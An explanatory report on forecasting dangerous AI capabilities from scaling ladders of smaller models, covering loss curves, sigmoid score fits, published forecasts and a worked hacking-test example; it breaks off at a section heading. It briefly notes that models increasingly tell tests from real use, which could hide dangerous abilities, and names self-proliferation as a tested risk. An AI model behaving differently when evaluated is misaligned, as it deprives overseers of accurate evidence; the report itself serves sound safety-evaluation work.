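# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from smaller models, and why the forecasts assume an unchanged training paradigm

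## What is forecast, from what evidence, and what must stay the same

Capability forecasting means estimating, before a large AI model is trained, what it will be able to do. The forecaster fits a curve to results from smaller or older models and extends it to the planned model. Companies, outside evaluators and governments forecast many abilities, but the ones that matter most for safety are those that could cause serious harm. These forecasts assume that the developer will make the new model in much the same way as the smaller or older ones.

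### What the tests measure, and why developers want the result early

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack unaided. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities worth testing for, including deception, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, which means escaping from the developer's computers and running copies elsewhere. Another is cyber-offence, which covers finding weaknesses in software, writing code to exploit them, and avoiding detection once inside a network. Forecasts from smaller models mostly concern abilities like these. The paper assigns the question of whether a model is inclined to use them for harm to a separate set of tests, called alignment evaluations.

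Developers set capability thresholds in advance and must apply stricter safeguards when a model reaches one. Those safeguards take time to build. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had already built, had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold. Roughly, a model at that threshold can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. By 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. A good forecast a year earlier might have let OpenAI set up isolated test environments and extra monitoring beforehand.

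Developers can also change the decision to train a model more easily before they spend the money. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models before a big training run, forecast its results, and then delay it, alter the training method or settle for a smaller model if the forecast looked bad. But as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, a developer can test a model's abilities only during and after development, though it usually knows beforehand how much computation it will use. So forecasters try to predict the model's abilities from the amount of computation.

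### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, the model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Loss is the model's average error at this prediction, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

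Architecture means the structure of the network. Most leading models use the Transformer, in which a mechanism called attention helps the model pick out the parts of the input that matter for the word being processed. The training regime is the sequence of training stages and their objectives. Post-training follows pre-training and may include further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, where the model receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps before answering.

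A recipe is everything about how a developer makes a model except its scale: architecture, data, objective and later training. A scaling ladder is a series of models that share one recipe and differ in training compute. A model family is a looser grouping of models of different sizes that one developer made in broadly the same way.

### The two curves

For loss, forecasters use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss or a test score to compute, model size or data. Its usual form is a power law with a floor:

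L(C) = E + aC^(−α)

E is the loss that remains however much compute the developer spends. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) identifies it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even a perfect reader would face. (Nobody can deduce the next surname in a list of strangers.) The rest, aC^(−α), is the reducible loss. The number a sets how high it stands at a given amount of compute, and a more efficient recipe can have a lower a. The scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls: each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). Subtract E, take logarithms, and the curve becomes a straight line,

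log(L − E) = log a − α log C

which the forecaster fits to the small runs and extends to the right. An early version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had no floor and an exponent of about 0.052. At that rate ten times the compute takes about 11% off the loss, and halving the loss takes roughly 600,000 times the compute.

The simple curve in C holds only if every model follows the same rule, dividing its compute between size and data in the best way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* starts from a formula with two variables, L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q, in which one term reflects limited model size and the other limited data (p and q are the paper's two exponents, relettered here). Under the best division, N grows as C^(q/(p+q)) and D as C^(p/(p+q)), so both terms shrink as 1/C^α, with α = pq/(p+q). If a developer trains a small model on far more text than this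 rule prescribes, to make it cheap to run, the model will be off the curve even if nothing else has changed.

Test scores need a different shape, because a score cannot go below zero or above full marks. The usual choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of compute or a measure of general ability, m is the value of x at which the model scores 50%, and k sets how steeply the score rises around m. For some tests the curve also needs a different ceiling, or a floor, since guessing earns 25% on a four-option quiz. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a curve with a floor.

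The table uses made-up values to show how the two curves differ. The loss column uses E = 1.7, α = 0.15 and a reducible loss of 0.8 at 10²² FLOP. The score column uses a midpoint of 10²⁵ FLOP and k = 2 for each factor of ten in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.50 | 0.2% |
| 10²³ | 2.27 | 1.8% |
| 10²⁴ | 2.10 | 12% |
| 10²⁵ | 1.98 | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 1.90 | 88% |

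Loss declines gradually down the whole table. The score barely changes over the first two rows, then covers most of its range in the next three. On a test of 200 tasks, the smallest model would on average solve less than one. A forecaster who had only the two smallest models could see a clear improvement in loss but would know almost nothing about k or m.

### What the forecaster has to know

The most controlled evidence comes from smaller models trained with the same recipe as the large one. The forecaster can measure compute and loss exactly, but must have the recipe, settle it before the large run, and pay for the series of smaller runs, so in practice the forecaster is the developer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind, using a power law with a constant minimum loss, fitted to smaller models "trained using the same methodology", and a separate curve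 for some coding scores.

An outsider can instead forecast from other developers' models, using their test scores, an estimate of the compute used to train each one, and a compute figure for the planned model. The estimates can be unreliable because most frontier developers no longer disclose training compute, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) observed in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Training methods also differ in efficiency, so models trained with the same compute can differ in ability. Some forecasting methods correct for this separately for each model family, but they require test results from at least one model in a new family to predict the rest.

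A forecaster can also ignore the inputs and follow the trend in scores over time. Release dates and scores are usually public, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how any model was trained, only to guess when the new model will appear. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that there is no inherent reason for a date to influence performance. They used it as a stand-in for training compute and the efficiency of methods, which have grown together.

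### Three links from compute to danger

Whatever the evidence, a forecast of danger has three links, and each can fail separately.

One link in the forecast uses compute (or the date) to predict loss or general ability. General ability here means a single number that summarises a model, such as a combined score on many tests or a rating based on which of two answers users prefer.

The next step is to predict the score on a particular test from the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes the common two-stage method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Some forecasters skip loss and fit the score to compute directly. The link from loss to score is less reliable than the one from compute to loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on it in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream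 Tasks* and found a close fit to a straight line, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. That counts against the straight-line method in particular. A more flexible curve might do better, but it would also take more data to fit.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort put into the prompts, tools and software around a model to get the best performance from it. Pimpale and colleagues used a deliberately simple set-up, with which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The best public set-up known to use that model reached 62.2%. A sigmoid fitted to scores from one level of elicitation therefore forecasts scores at that level.

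The last step, from test score to real danger, involves hardly any mathematics. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out two premises that safety arguments often rely on, neither of them secure: that a model which does not show a capability under test probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see warning signs before the dangerous capability arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well on tests and worse on real work, which would make a high score less alarming than it looks. It also notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats a test result as an estimate of the lower bound on what a model can do. A score can therefore overstate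 or understate the danger, and even a perfect forecast of the score would not reduce that error.

### Paradigm continuity

The forecaster estimates E, a, α, k and m from particular models, so the estimates can depend on how those models were made. Paradigm continuity is the assumption that the developer makes the new model in the same way, so that the fitted links still hold for it.

How much must stay the same depends on the evidence. A forecast from a scaling ladder requires the training recipe itself to stay the same. If the evidence is other developers' models, the new recipe must fall within the range of theirs. A forecast from a trend over time allows recipes to change, since they improved throughout the period it covers, but they must keep improving at about the same pace. Pimpale and colleagues listed this last assumption among their limitations. They fitted almost all their predictions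 to models whose gains came mainly from pre-training, and they warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might invalidate those predictions and bring faster progress.

A forecast can be wrong even if the training paradigm stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". They have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but results could still depart from the trend at the next one.

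Changes to a model differ in how much of the forecast they leave standing. From mild to severe:

1. More scale. Only size, data and compute grow. Every fitted number carries over, unless the curve bends.
2. A changed data mix, say with more computer code in it. Different text has a different entropy, so E moves, and losses on the old and new mixes are not comparable unless the developer measures both models on the same reserved text. The link to test scores can shift too: a model that has read more code may do better on a hacking test than its overall loss would suggest.
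3. A new training regime, such as long reinforcement learning after text prediction. The pre-training loss can land exactly on its curve while the scores jump, because the gain comes after the stage that the curve covers. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives post-training as one reason why pre-training compute is a poor guide to a finished model's performance.
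4. A new architecture. Now a and α may both be different, and the developer needs a new ladder to find them. The old link from loss to score might survive, but somebody has to check.
5. A system with no comparable loss at all, for instance one that learns only from rewards for finished tasks. There is nothing to enter into L(C), and the forecaster is left with scores against compute or against time.

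Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another, fall somewhere near the bottom of this list. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports scaling exponents similar to those of standard models but a higher irreducible loss, E. If E were simply the entropy of the text, it should not depend on the model, so the fitted E must partly reflect the method. The same loss in two kinds of model therefore need not mean the same ability.

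The order is a rule of thumb. It ranks changes by how much the forecaster has to refit, not by how far the model's abilities will jump. Even the mild changes are not always harmless, since Lourie and colleagues found that seemingly benign changes to an experiment could completely change the trend from loss to score.

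## Extrapolating from small runs of the same recipe

Developers who extrapolate from a scaling ladder have accurately forecast the loss of models trained with far more compute. Forecasts of test scores have been less consistently accurate, and most of them were for multiple-choice tests, which are very different from testing whether a model can break into a network.

### Building the ladder

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole procedure for two of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models. One has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens of text. The other has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion tokens.

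The developer starts by fixing the recipe. Some settings have to change with model size, so the developer fixes a rule for choosing them at each size. For example, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was about three times higher in the smallest ladder model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Training also normally lowers the learning rate towards the end, but the 7-billion-parameter run had stopped before its planned finish. Bhagia and colleagues therefore trained that model on another 50 billion tokens while lowering the rate to its intended final level, as in the small runs. Without that step, the model might have missed the curve for a reason unrelated to scale.

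A training step that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that finishing an 8-billion-parameter model's training on practice problems for GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, raised its score on that test by 24%. The same treatment made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, so a forecast based on the small model's gain would have greatly overestimated the large model's.

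For the ladder, Bhagia and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on four amounts of text each, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The sixteen runs used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used for the two target models. Varying size and data separately let them fit the two-variable loss formula from the previous section. They needed that formula because the 7-billion-parameter target was trained on nearly 600 tokens per parameter, far too many for the simple curve in compute to apply.

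The loss in their formula is a special one. They measured how improbable each model found the correct answers to the test questions, per byte of text, and called this the task loss. They then fitted a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the distance from that score to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k is negative because a higher loss means a lower score. Sixteen finished models would give only sixteen points, so they also used checkpoints (copies of each model saved during training), which gave them about 1,400. They smoothed the values, dropped the first tenth of every run as too noisy, and added one artificial point with zero loss and a perfect score. The ladder models were far from that point, so the top of the curve depends partly on the assumption that zero loss means a perfect score.

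To make the forecast, the developer puts the planned size and amount of data into the loss formula, then puts the resulting loss into the sigmoid. Before trusting the answer, the developer should leave the largest small run out of the fit and try to predict it. This is a backtest, which means fitting a method to some models and scoring it on others whose results are already known. If the fit misses a run ten times larger than the rest, nobody should use it for a model a thousand times larger. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, as the worked example at the end of this section shows.

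### GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are those OpenAI made for GPT-4 in 2023. The company predicted the model's final loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It fitted a power law to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

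OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions. For each problem it estimated the pass rate p, the share of attempts that work, and fitted

−mean(log p) = A / C^α

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. (The letters here follow this report's usage.)

The forecast covered only part of the test because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves makes the average infinite. Very low pass rates are nearly as troublesome, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average will have no successes in about 37% of batches of 10,000 attempts. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. It dropped the 15 hardest and sorted the others into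 six difficulty groups based on the smaller models' performance.

OpenAI published the plot for the third-easiest group of problems, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI had registered these predictions before training finished and said it planned to do the same for other abilities.

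This is good evidence that a well-run ladder can work over a factor of a thousand. But outsiders cannot check it closely, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and method, and gave no numerical error for either forecast. OpenAI also had to leave out tasks that its small models could not do yet, and those are mostly what a developer worried about a dangerous ability wants to know about.

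For one task in the same report, Hindsight Neglect, extending the trend from earlier models would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given its odds and stakes, when the actual outcome points to the opposite answer. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The older models in that comparison were ones OpenAI already offered to customers, and OpenAI did not present them as a series trained with one recipe, so scale may not fully explain the results. Still, if a dangerous ability followed the same pattern, results from smaller models would look reassuring until a larger model reversed the trend.

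### Through the loss, or straight to the score

Meta forecast the accuracy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 by first predicting its loss. It trained small models of several sizes at each of a range of compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. For each budget, it fitted a parabola to the losses and took the minimum as the best model size. With these best models, it fitted a line from compute to task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and then a sigmoid from task loss to accuracy. The flagship used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run, and scored slightly higher than the forecast.

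That is impressive for one test, but the forecast was easier than the factor of 3,800 makes it sound. Meta also used its older Llama 2 models to fit the sigmoid, and the largest of them had used about a fiftieth of the flagship's compute, so the step from loss to score was a much shorter extrapolation. Those models had a different data mix and a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so Meta was relying on the link between loss and score to hold across a change of recipe. It seems to have held here. The finished flagship answers 96.9% of the ARC Challenge questions correctly, and if the version that Meta forecast was similarly close to the ceiling, the sigmoid was almost flat there, so even a fairly poor estimate of the loss would have given about the right score.

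Bhagia and colleagues tested the Allen Institute's ladder more broadly, on eight benchmarks. Its predictions were within two points of the actual accuracy for both target models on four of them, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The predictions were worst on ARC Challenge, where they were about 17% away from the true value for both models.

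In their results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the error in the predicted loss was a poor guide to the error in the predicted score. On OpenBookQA, a small science quiz, they predicted the loss to within 1.3% but missed the score by 10.6% of its value. On CommonsenseQA, the loss was off by 11.7% and the score by only 4.2%. On Social IQa, the errors from predicting the loss and from converting it to a score partly cancelled. When they used the loss on ordinary web text instead of the task loss, the ARC Challenge error fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but the HellaSwag error rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. A forecaster has to choose between these measures before knowing which will be more accurate.

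The alternative is to skip the loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Jakub Krajewski, Amitis Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted the score Q directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

This resembles OpenAI's HumanEval formula, but it takes the logarithm of the average score instead of averaging the logarithms for each problem. A few unsolved problems therefore do no harm, as long as the model solves some of the others. Despite having only two fitted numbers, the curve is S-shaped. For quizzes on which guessing earns marks, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero:

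Q′ = (Q − Q_guess) / (1 − Q_guess)

A score of 40% on a four-option quiz becomes 20%.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted a simple power law to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and used it to predict the scores of larger runs on twelve benchmarks. The average error was about 1.5 points in one of the paper's tables and 2.0 in another. GSM8K was the hardest to predict, with an error of 5.6 points. A two-step method tested the same way was off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the curve used to convert loss to score. They attribute this to compounding, because the second curve can enlarge an error in the predicted loss. They also tried a direct formula with more fitted numbers, which matched the runs used for fitting more closely than the simple power law but predicted the larger runs slightly less well.

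Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data in a single step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. But each team compared its method with its own version of the other's, and Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further. Their targets were about 80 and 200 times bigger than the largest run in their fit, while those of Krajewski and colleagues were at most 6.7 times bigger. Krajewski and colleagues also discarded any run that scored less than five points above guessing, because such scores are noisy and distort the fit. The direct method therefore has the better results over short extrapolations, but none of these papers tests Krajewski and colleagues' formula over long ones.

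A smaller study shows how much forecast accuracy depends on keeping the same recipe. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (Montgomery, Park and colleagues, 2025) fits scores to training compute and prompt length, using versions of just two Llama 2 models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which used over five times the compute of any model in the fit, the forecast errors on three kinds of task were about 3 points or less. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 beat its forecast for common-sense reasoning by 26 points, although it had used less compute than the models in the fit. The other errors on Google's and Alibaba's models were all under 10 points, but still much larger than the errors within the Llama 2 family.

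### Answers that the model has to write

A quiz with four options is convenient to forecast, because even a weak model gives some probability to the right answer. Most tests of dangerous capabilities ask the model to produce something, such as a working exploit. Mathematics problems are closer to this, and Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used 128 from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. Their models came from Pythia, a public family of eight sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted

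−log(pass-at-k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

with separate values of E₀, C₀ and α for each k.

The target was the largest Pythia model, trained with 2.16 × 10²² FLOP. On GSM8K, forecasts of the pass rate for one or a hundred attempts became reliable only once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. Forecasts for 10,000 attempts needed models within a factor of about 30. The error for one or a hundred attempts still levelled off at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate were 5%, that would mean a forecast of about 3.7% or 6.7%.

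Schaeffer and colleagues tried two other formulas. One used model size and data in place of compute. It fitted the existing models more closely but was hardly better at predicting the largest. The other used the probability a model assigns to a correct written-out solution. Its fitted parameters stabilized early, with models that used up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, which makes it attractive for long-range forecasting. However, its forecasts were only about as accurate as the others. A developer would also have to forecast the large model's probabilities first, because it can't measure them before training.

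Their fit also shows that a curve can be reasonable for one recipe and badly wrong for others. For a single attempt at GSM8K, E₀ came out at about 2, which would cap the pass rate at e⁻², or about 14%, however much compute anyone uses. Meta's largest Llama 3 model scored 96.8%. The cap may be a real limit of Pythia's recipe, or it may be an artifact of fitting this formula to models that are all weak at mathematics.

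The table collects the ranges and errors. "Stretch" is the target's compute divided by that of the largest small run in the fit.

| Forecast | Stretch | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4's loss on code | at least 10,000 | very small on the plot; no figure published |
| OpenAI, part of HumanEval | at least 1,000 | small for most groups of problems; no figure published |
| Meta, ARC Challenge through the loss | 3,800 (much less for the step from loss to score) | slight underestimate |
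| Bhagia and colleagues, eight quizzes through the loss | about 80 and 200 | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |
| Krajewski and colleagues, twelve benchmarks directly | up to 6.7 | 1.5 to 2.0 points on average |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, GSM8K directly | up to about 100 | about 10% of the negative log pass rate |

The stretches in the first three rows are far longer than in the others, but those rows come from developers reporting on their own flagship models, with only one or two measures per row. A developer would have had less reason to publish a failed forecast.

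### How often scores follow a curve

Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider range of tasks. The 39% success rate mentioned earlier is 18 of 46 tasks, on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested a series of Transformers in 2024. On some of the other 28, larger models did worse. On others, the score rose and fell, jumped around too much to fit, or showed no trend. On the rest, it stayed flat and then rose sharply, more like a sigmoid than a line.

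A seemingly harmless change, such as measuring loss on different text, can disrupt a trend. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on two different collections of text followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When they measured loss on computer code instead, one collection looked clearly better. On CoQA, a reading test, the same switch reversed which collection looked better.

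Lourie and colleagues then compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that had used many of the same tests. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell as scale increased in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in architecture, prompts and the number of answer options. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in the second project, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. On another test, the software in Gadre's project had marked the wrong answers as correct, so Lourie's team excluded it.

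Krajewski and colleagues cite this work as an example of the view they dispute. They argue that scores become predictable once the data mix is fixed and the models are past a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Below that level, the fits are fragile. When they trained on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, while scores on eight other tasks still followed the curve. Their formula is also S-shaped, so a task whose scores start flat and then climb can still fit it.

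That last point is fair, since Lourie and colleagues counted sigmoid-like tasks as irregular. But an S-shaped curve doesn't fit the tasks on which scores fell or varied erratically. Krajewski and colleagues also tested twelve popular benchmarks rather than the 46 assorted tasks. They acknowledge that scores on composite tests, or tests with a pass mark, can still appear to jump or decline. They fitted their curves only to standard Transformers trained with one recipe, before any post-training.

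The compute threshold is the more serious difficulty for safety work. A developer learns where the threshold is by crossing it. If every small run falls below it, as is probably usual for a dangerous ability, nothing in the fit will show that it is unreliable. Lourie and colleagues say that their results describe current practice and that better methods may overcome the problem. For now, both sides would have the developer check each task separately before relying on its curve.

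### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a hacking test on which guessing scores 0%. Three models trained with the same recipe, using 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, score 2%, 5% and 12%. The developer plans to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP.

A sigmoid becomes a straight line when the forecaster replaces each score p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The three scores become −3.89, −2.94 and −1.99. The line that fits them best has a height of −2.94 at 10²¹ and rises by 0.95 for every tenfold increase in compute. The planned model is three such increases above 10²¹, so its log-odds are

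−2.94 + 3 × 0.95 = −0.09

which is a score of about 48%.

If the smallest run had scored 3% instead of 2%, a difference of two answers on a 200-question test, its log-odds would be −3.48, the slope would drop to 0.74, and the forecast would fall to about 36%. It would fall because a higher score for the smallest run makes improvement across the runs look slower.

The table repeats the calculation with the direct power law, −log Q = A/C^α. The other two runs stay at 5% and 12%.

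| Smallest run's score | Correct answers out of 200 | Forecast at 10²⁴, log-odds line | Forecast at 10²⁴, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 67% | 38% |
| 2% | 4 | 48% | 31% |
| 3% | 6 | 36% | 27% |

The forecast log-odds equal −1.17 times the smallest run's log-odds, plus 0.33 times the middle run's, plus 1.83 times the largest run's, so the forecast magnifies any error in the smallest or largest run's log-odds. The standard error of a measured log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the score, so low scores on short tests are the least certain. With 200 questions, the standard error is 0.51 for the smallest run, 0.32 for the middle one and 0.22 for the largest.

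Combining these three errors gives the forecast a standard error of 0.72 and a 95% interval from about 18% to 79%, which is nearly useless for a safety decision. With 2,000 questions, the interval narrows to between 37% and 59%. Both intervals treat the errors as independent and roughly normal, which is crude when a model has solved only four problems. With 200 questions, about two-thirds of the variance comes from the smallest run. That model is also the cheapest to test, so the developer should test it on more questions first. Giving less weight to the noisier runs in the fit helps only a little, narrowing the 200-question interval to about 21% to 76%.

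More questions won't remove the differences between training runs. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds give slightly different models. The seeds are the random numbers that set the starting parameters and the order of the data. Suppose changing the seed typically moves the log-odds by 0.2, enough to turn 5% into 6%. Even with unlimited questions, the forecast's interval would run from about 28% to 68%. Training four seeds at each rung and averaging them would halve the error and narrow the interval to between 37% and 58%. Repeating the two smaller runs takes little compute compared with the largest one, but the largest run has the most weight in the forecast, so the developer has to repeat it too.

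Some of this noise is visible in advance. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of a small model, and compared this with the error in predicting the 7-billion-parameter model's score from its loss. The correlation across ten quizzes was 0.82, but most of it comes from Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and the largest error. Without Winogrande, their figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. They also warn against quizzes with few questions, such as OpenBookQA, which has 500.

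None of these intervals accounts for the possibility of choosing the wrong curve. With the original scores, the log-odds line forecasts 48% and the power law forecasts 31%. One way to check the choice is to hold out the largest run, fit both curves to the two smaller runs, and predict the score at 10²². The line predicts 12% and the power law 10%. The measured score was 12%, but with 200 questions the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so this check can't show which curve is better, even though their final forecasts differ by 17 points.

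Krajewski and colleagues would have excluded the 2% run for being too close to chance, which would leave two points and no way to test the fit. The best way for the developer to fix this is to add one more run at 10²³ FLOP, which would use a tenth of the planned model's compute. The line predicts 26% at that scale and the power law predicts 21%. A test with 2,000 questions might be enough to tell these apart, but 200 would not.

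## Getting a signal when small models score near zero

On a harder hacking test than the one in the worked example, all three small models might score zero, leaving the developer with no trend to extend. Sigmoids with midpoints at 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP both fit three zeros almost perfectly, so the danger could be a model or two away or far beyond any planned budget. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get a usable signal from models that fail the test.

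### Sudden jumps, real and apparent

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concludes that extrapolating from smaller models' results alone cannot predict such an ability.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps to how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole sum right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers therefore sees scores near zero and then a jump. According to Quanta Magazine, when the researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, performance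 improved gradually as models got larger.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested partly trained models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. They replaced accuracy with two continuous scores, one of which was the probability the model gave to the right option. Both scores still improved little until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

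Whether a model acquires an ability can also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models that learned addition from different random seeds and were then tested on longer sums. Their scores fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous metric. If a dangerous ability behaves like this, a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump, or miss one, because of the seed.

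Whether a jump comes from the model or from the scoring matters less for safety work. An exploit with one wrong line usually fails, so the developer often needs to forecast the all-or-nothing score. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the same point about decisions in policy and business in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

### Why the wrong answers matter in multiple choice

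Multiple-choice scores can be hard to forecast even when small models do better than guessing. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to how evaluation software turns a model's probabilities into a score.

The software takes the probability that the model gives to each listed option, ignoring anything else the model might have written, and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. It marks the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. For example, a model that gives the correct option 0.4 on a four-option question gets it right if the other 0.6 is split evenly, with 0.2 on each wrong option, but gets it wrong if the whole 0.6 is on one wrong option.

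The table uses made-up numbers for three models of increasing size, and A is the correct option. The Brier score is continuous and adds up the squared differences between the rescaled probabilities and a perfect answer, so lower is better.

| Model | A | B | C | D | A's share of the four | Brier score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 40% | 0.48 | right |
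| Medium | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40% | 0.62 | wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 50% | 0.35 | right |

The probability of the correct option doubles at each step, a regular trend that is easy to forecast. But the medium model gets the question wrong because it assigns a higher probability to B, a tempting wrong answer. The Brier score also gets worse before it gets better. To forecast accuracy or the Brier score, the developer also has to forecast the probability of B.

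Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how common this is across five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. This fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that those of the listed options summed to one. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

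They argue that averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. When probability shifts from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was competing with the correct option, so the shifts don't cancel out. But the Allen Institute's ladder of small models still predicted MMLU and HellaSwag scores to within two points. A sigmoid fitted to real scores probably accounts for how probability is typically spread over the wrong options, at least while the training recipe stays the same. A new data mix could change which wrong options get high probability.

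Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. These probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct option. But models that gave the correct option the same probability could differ by several orders of magnitude on the wrong ones, and the researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

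### Continuous scores

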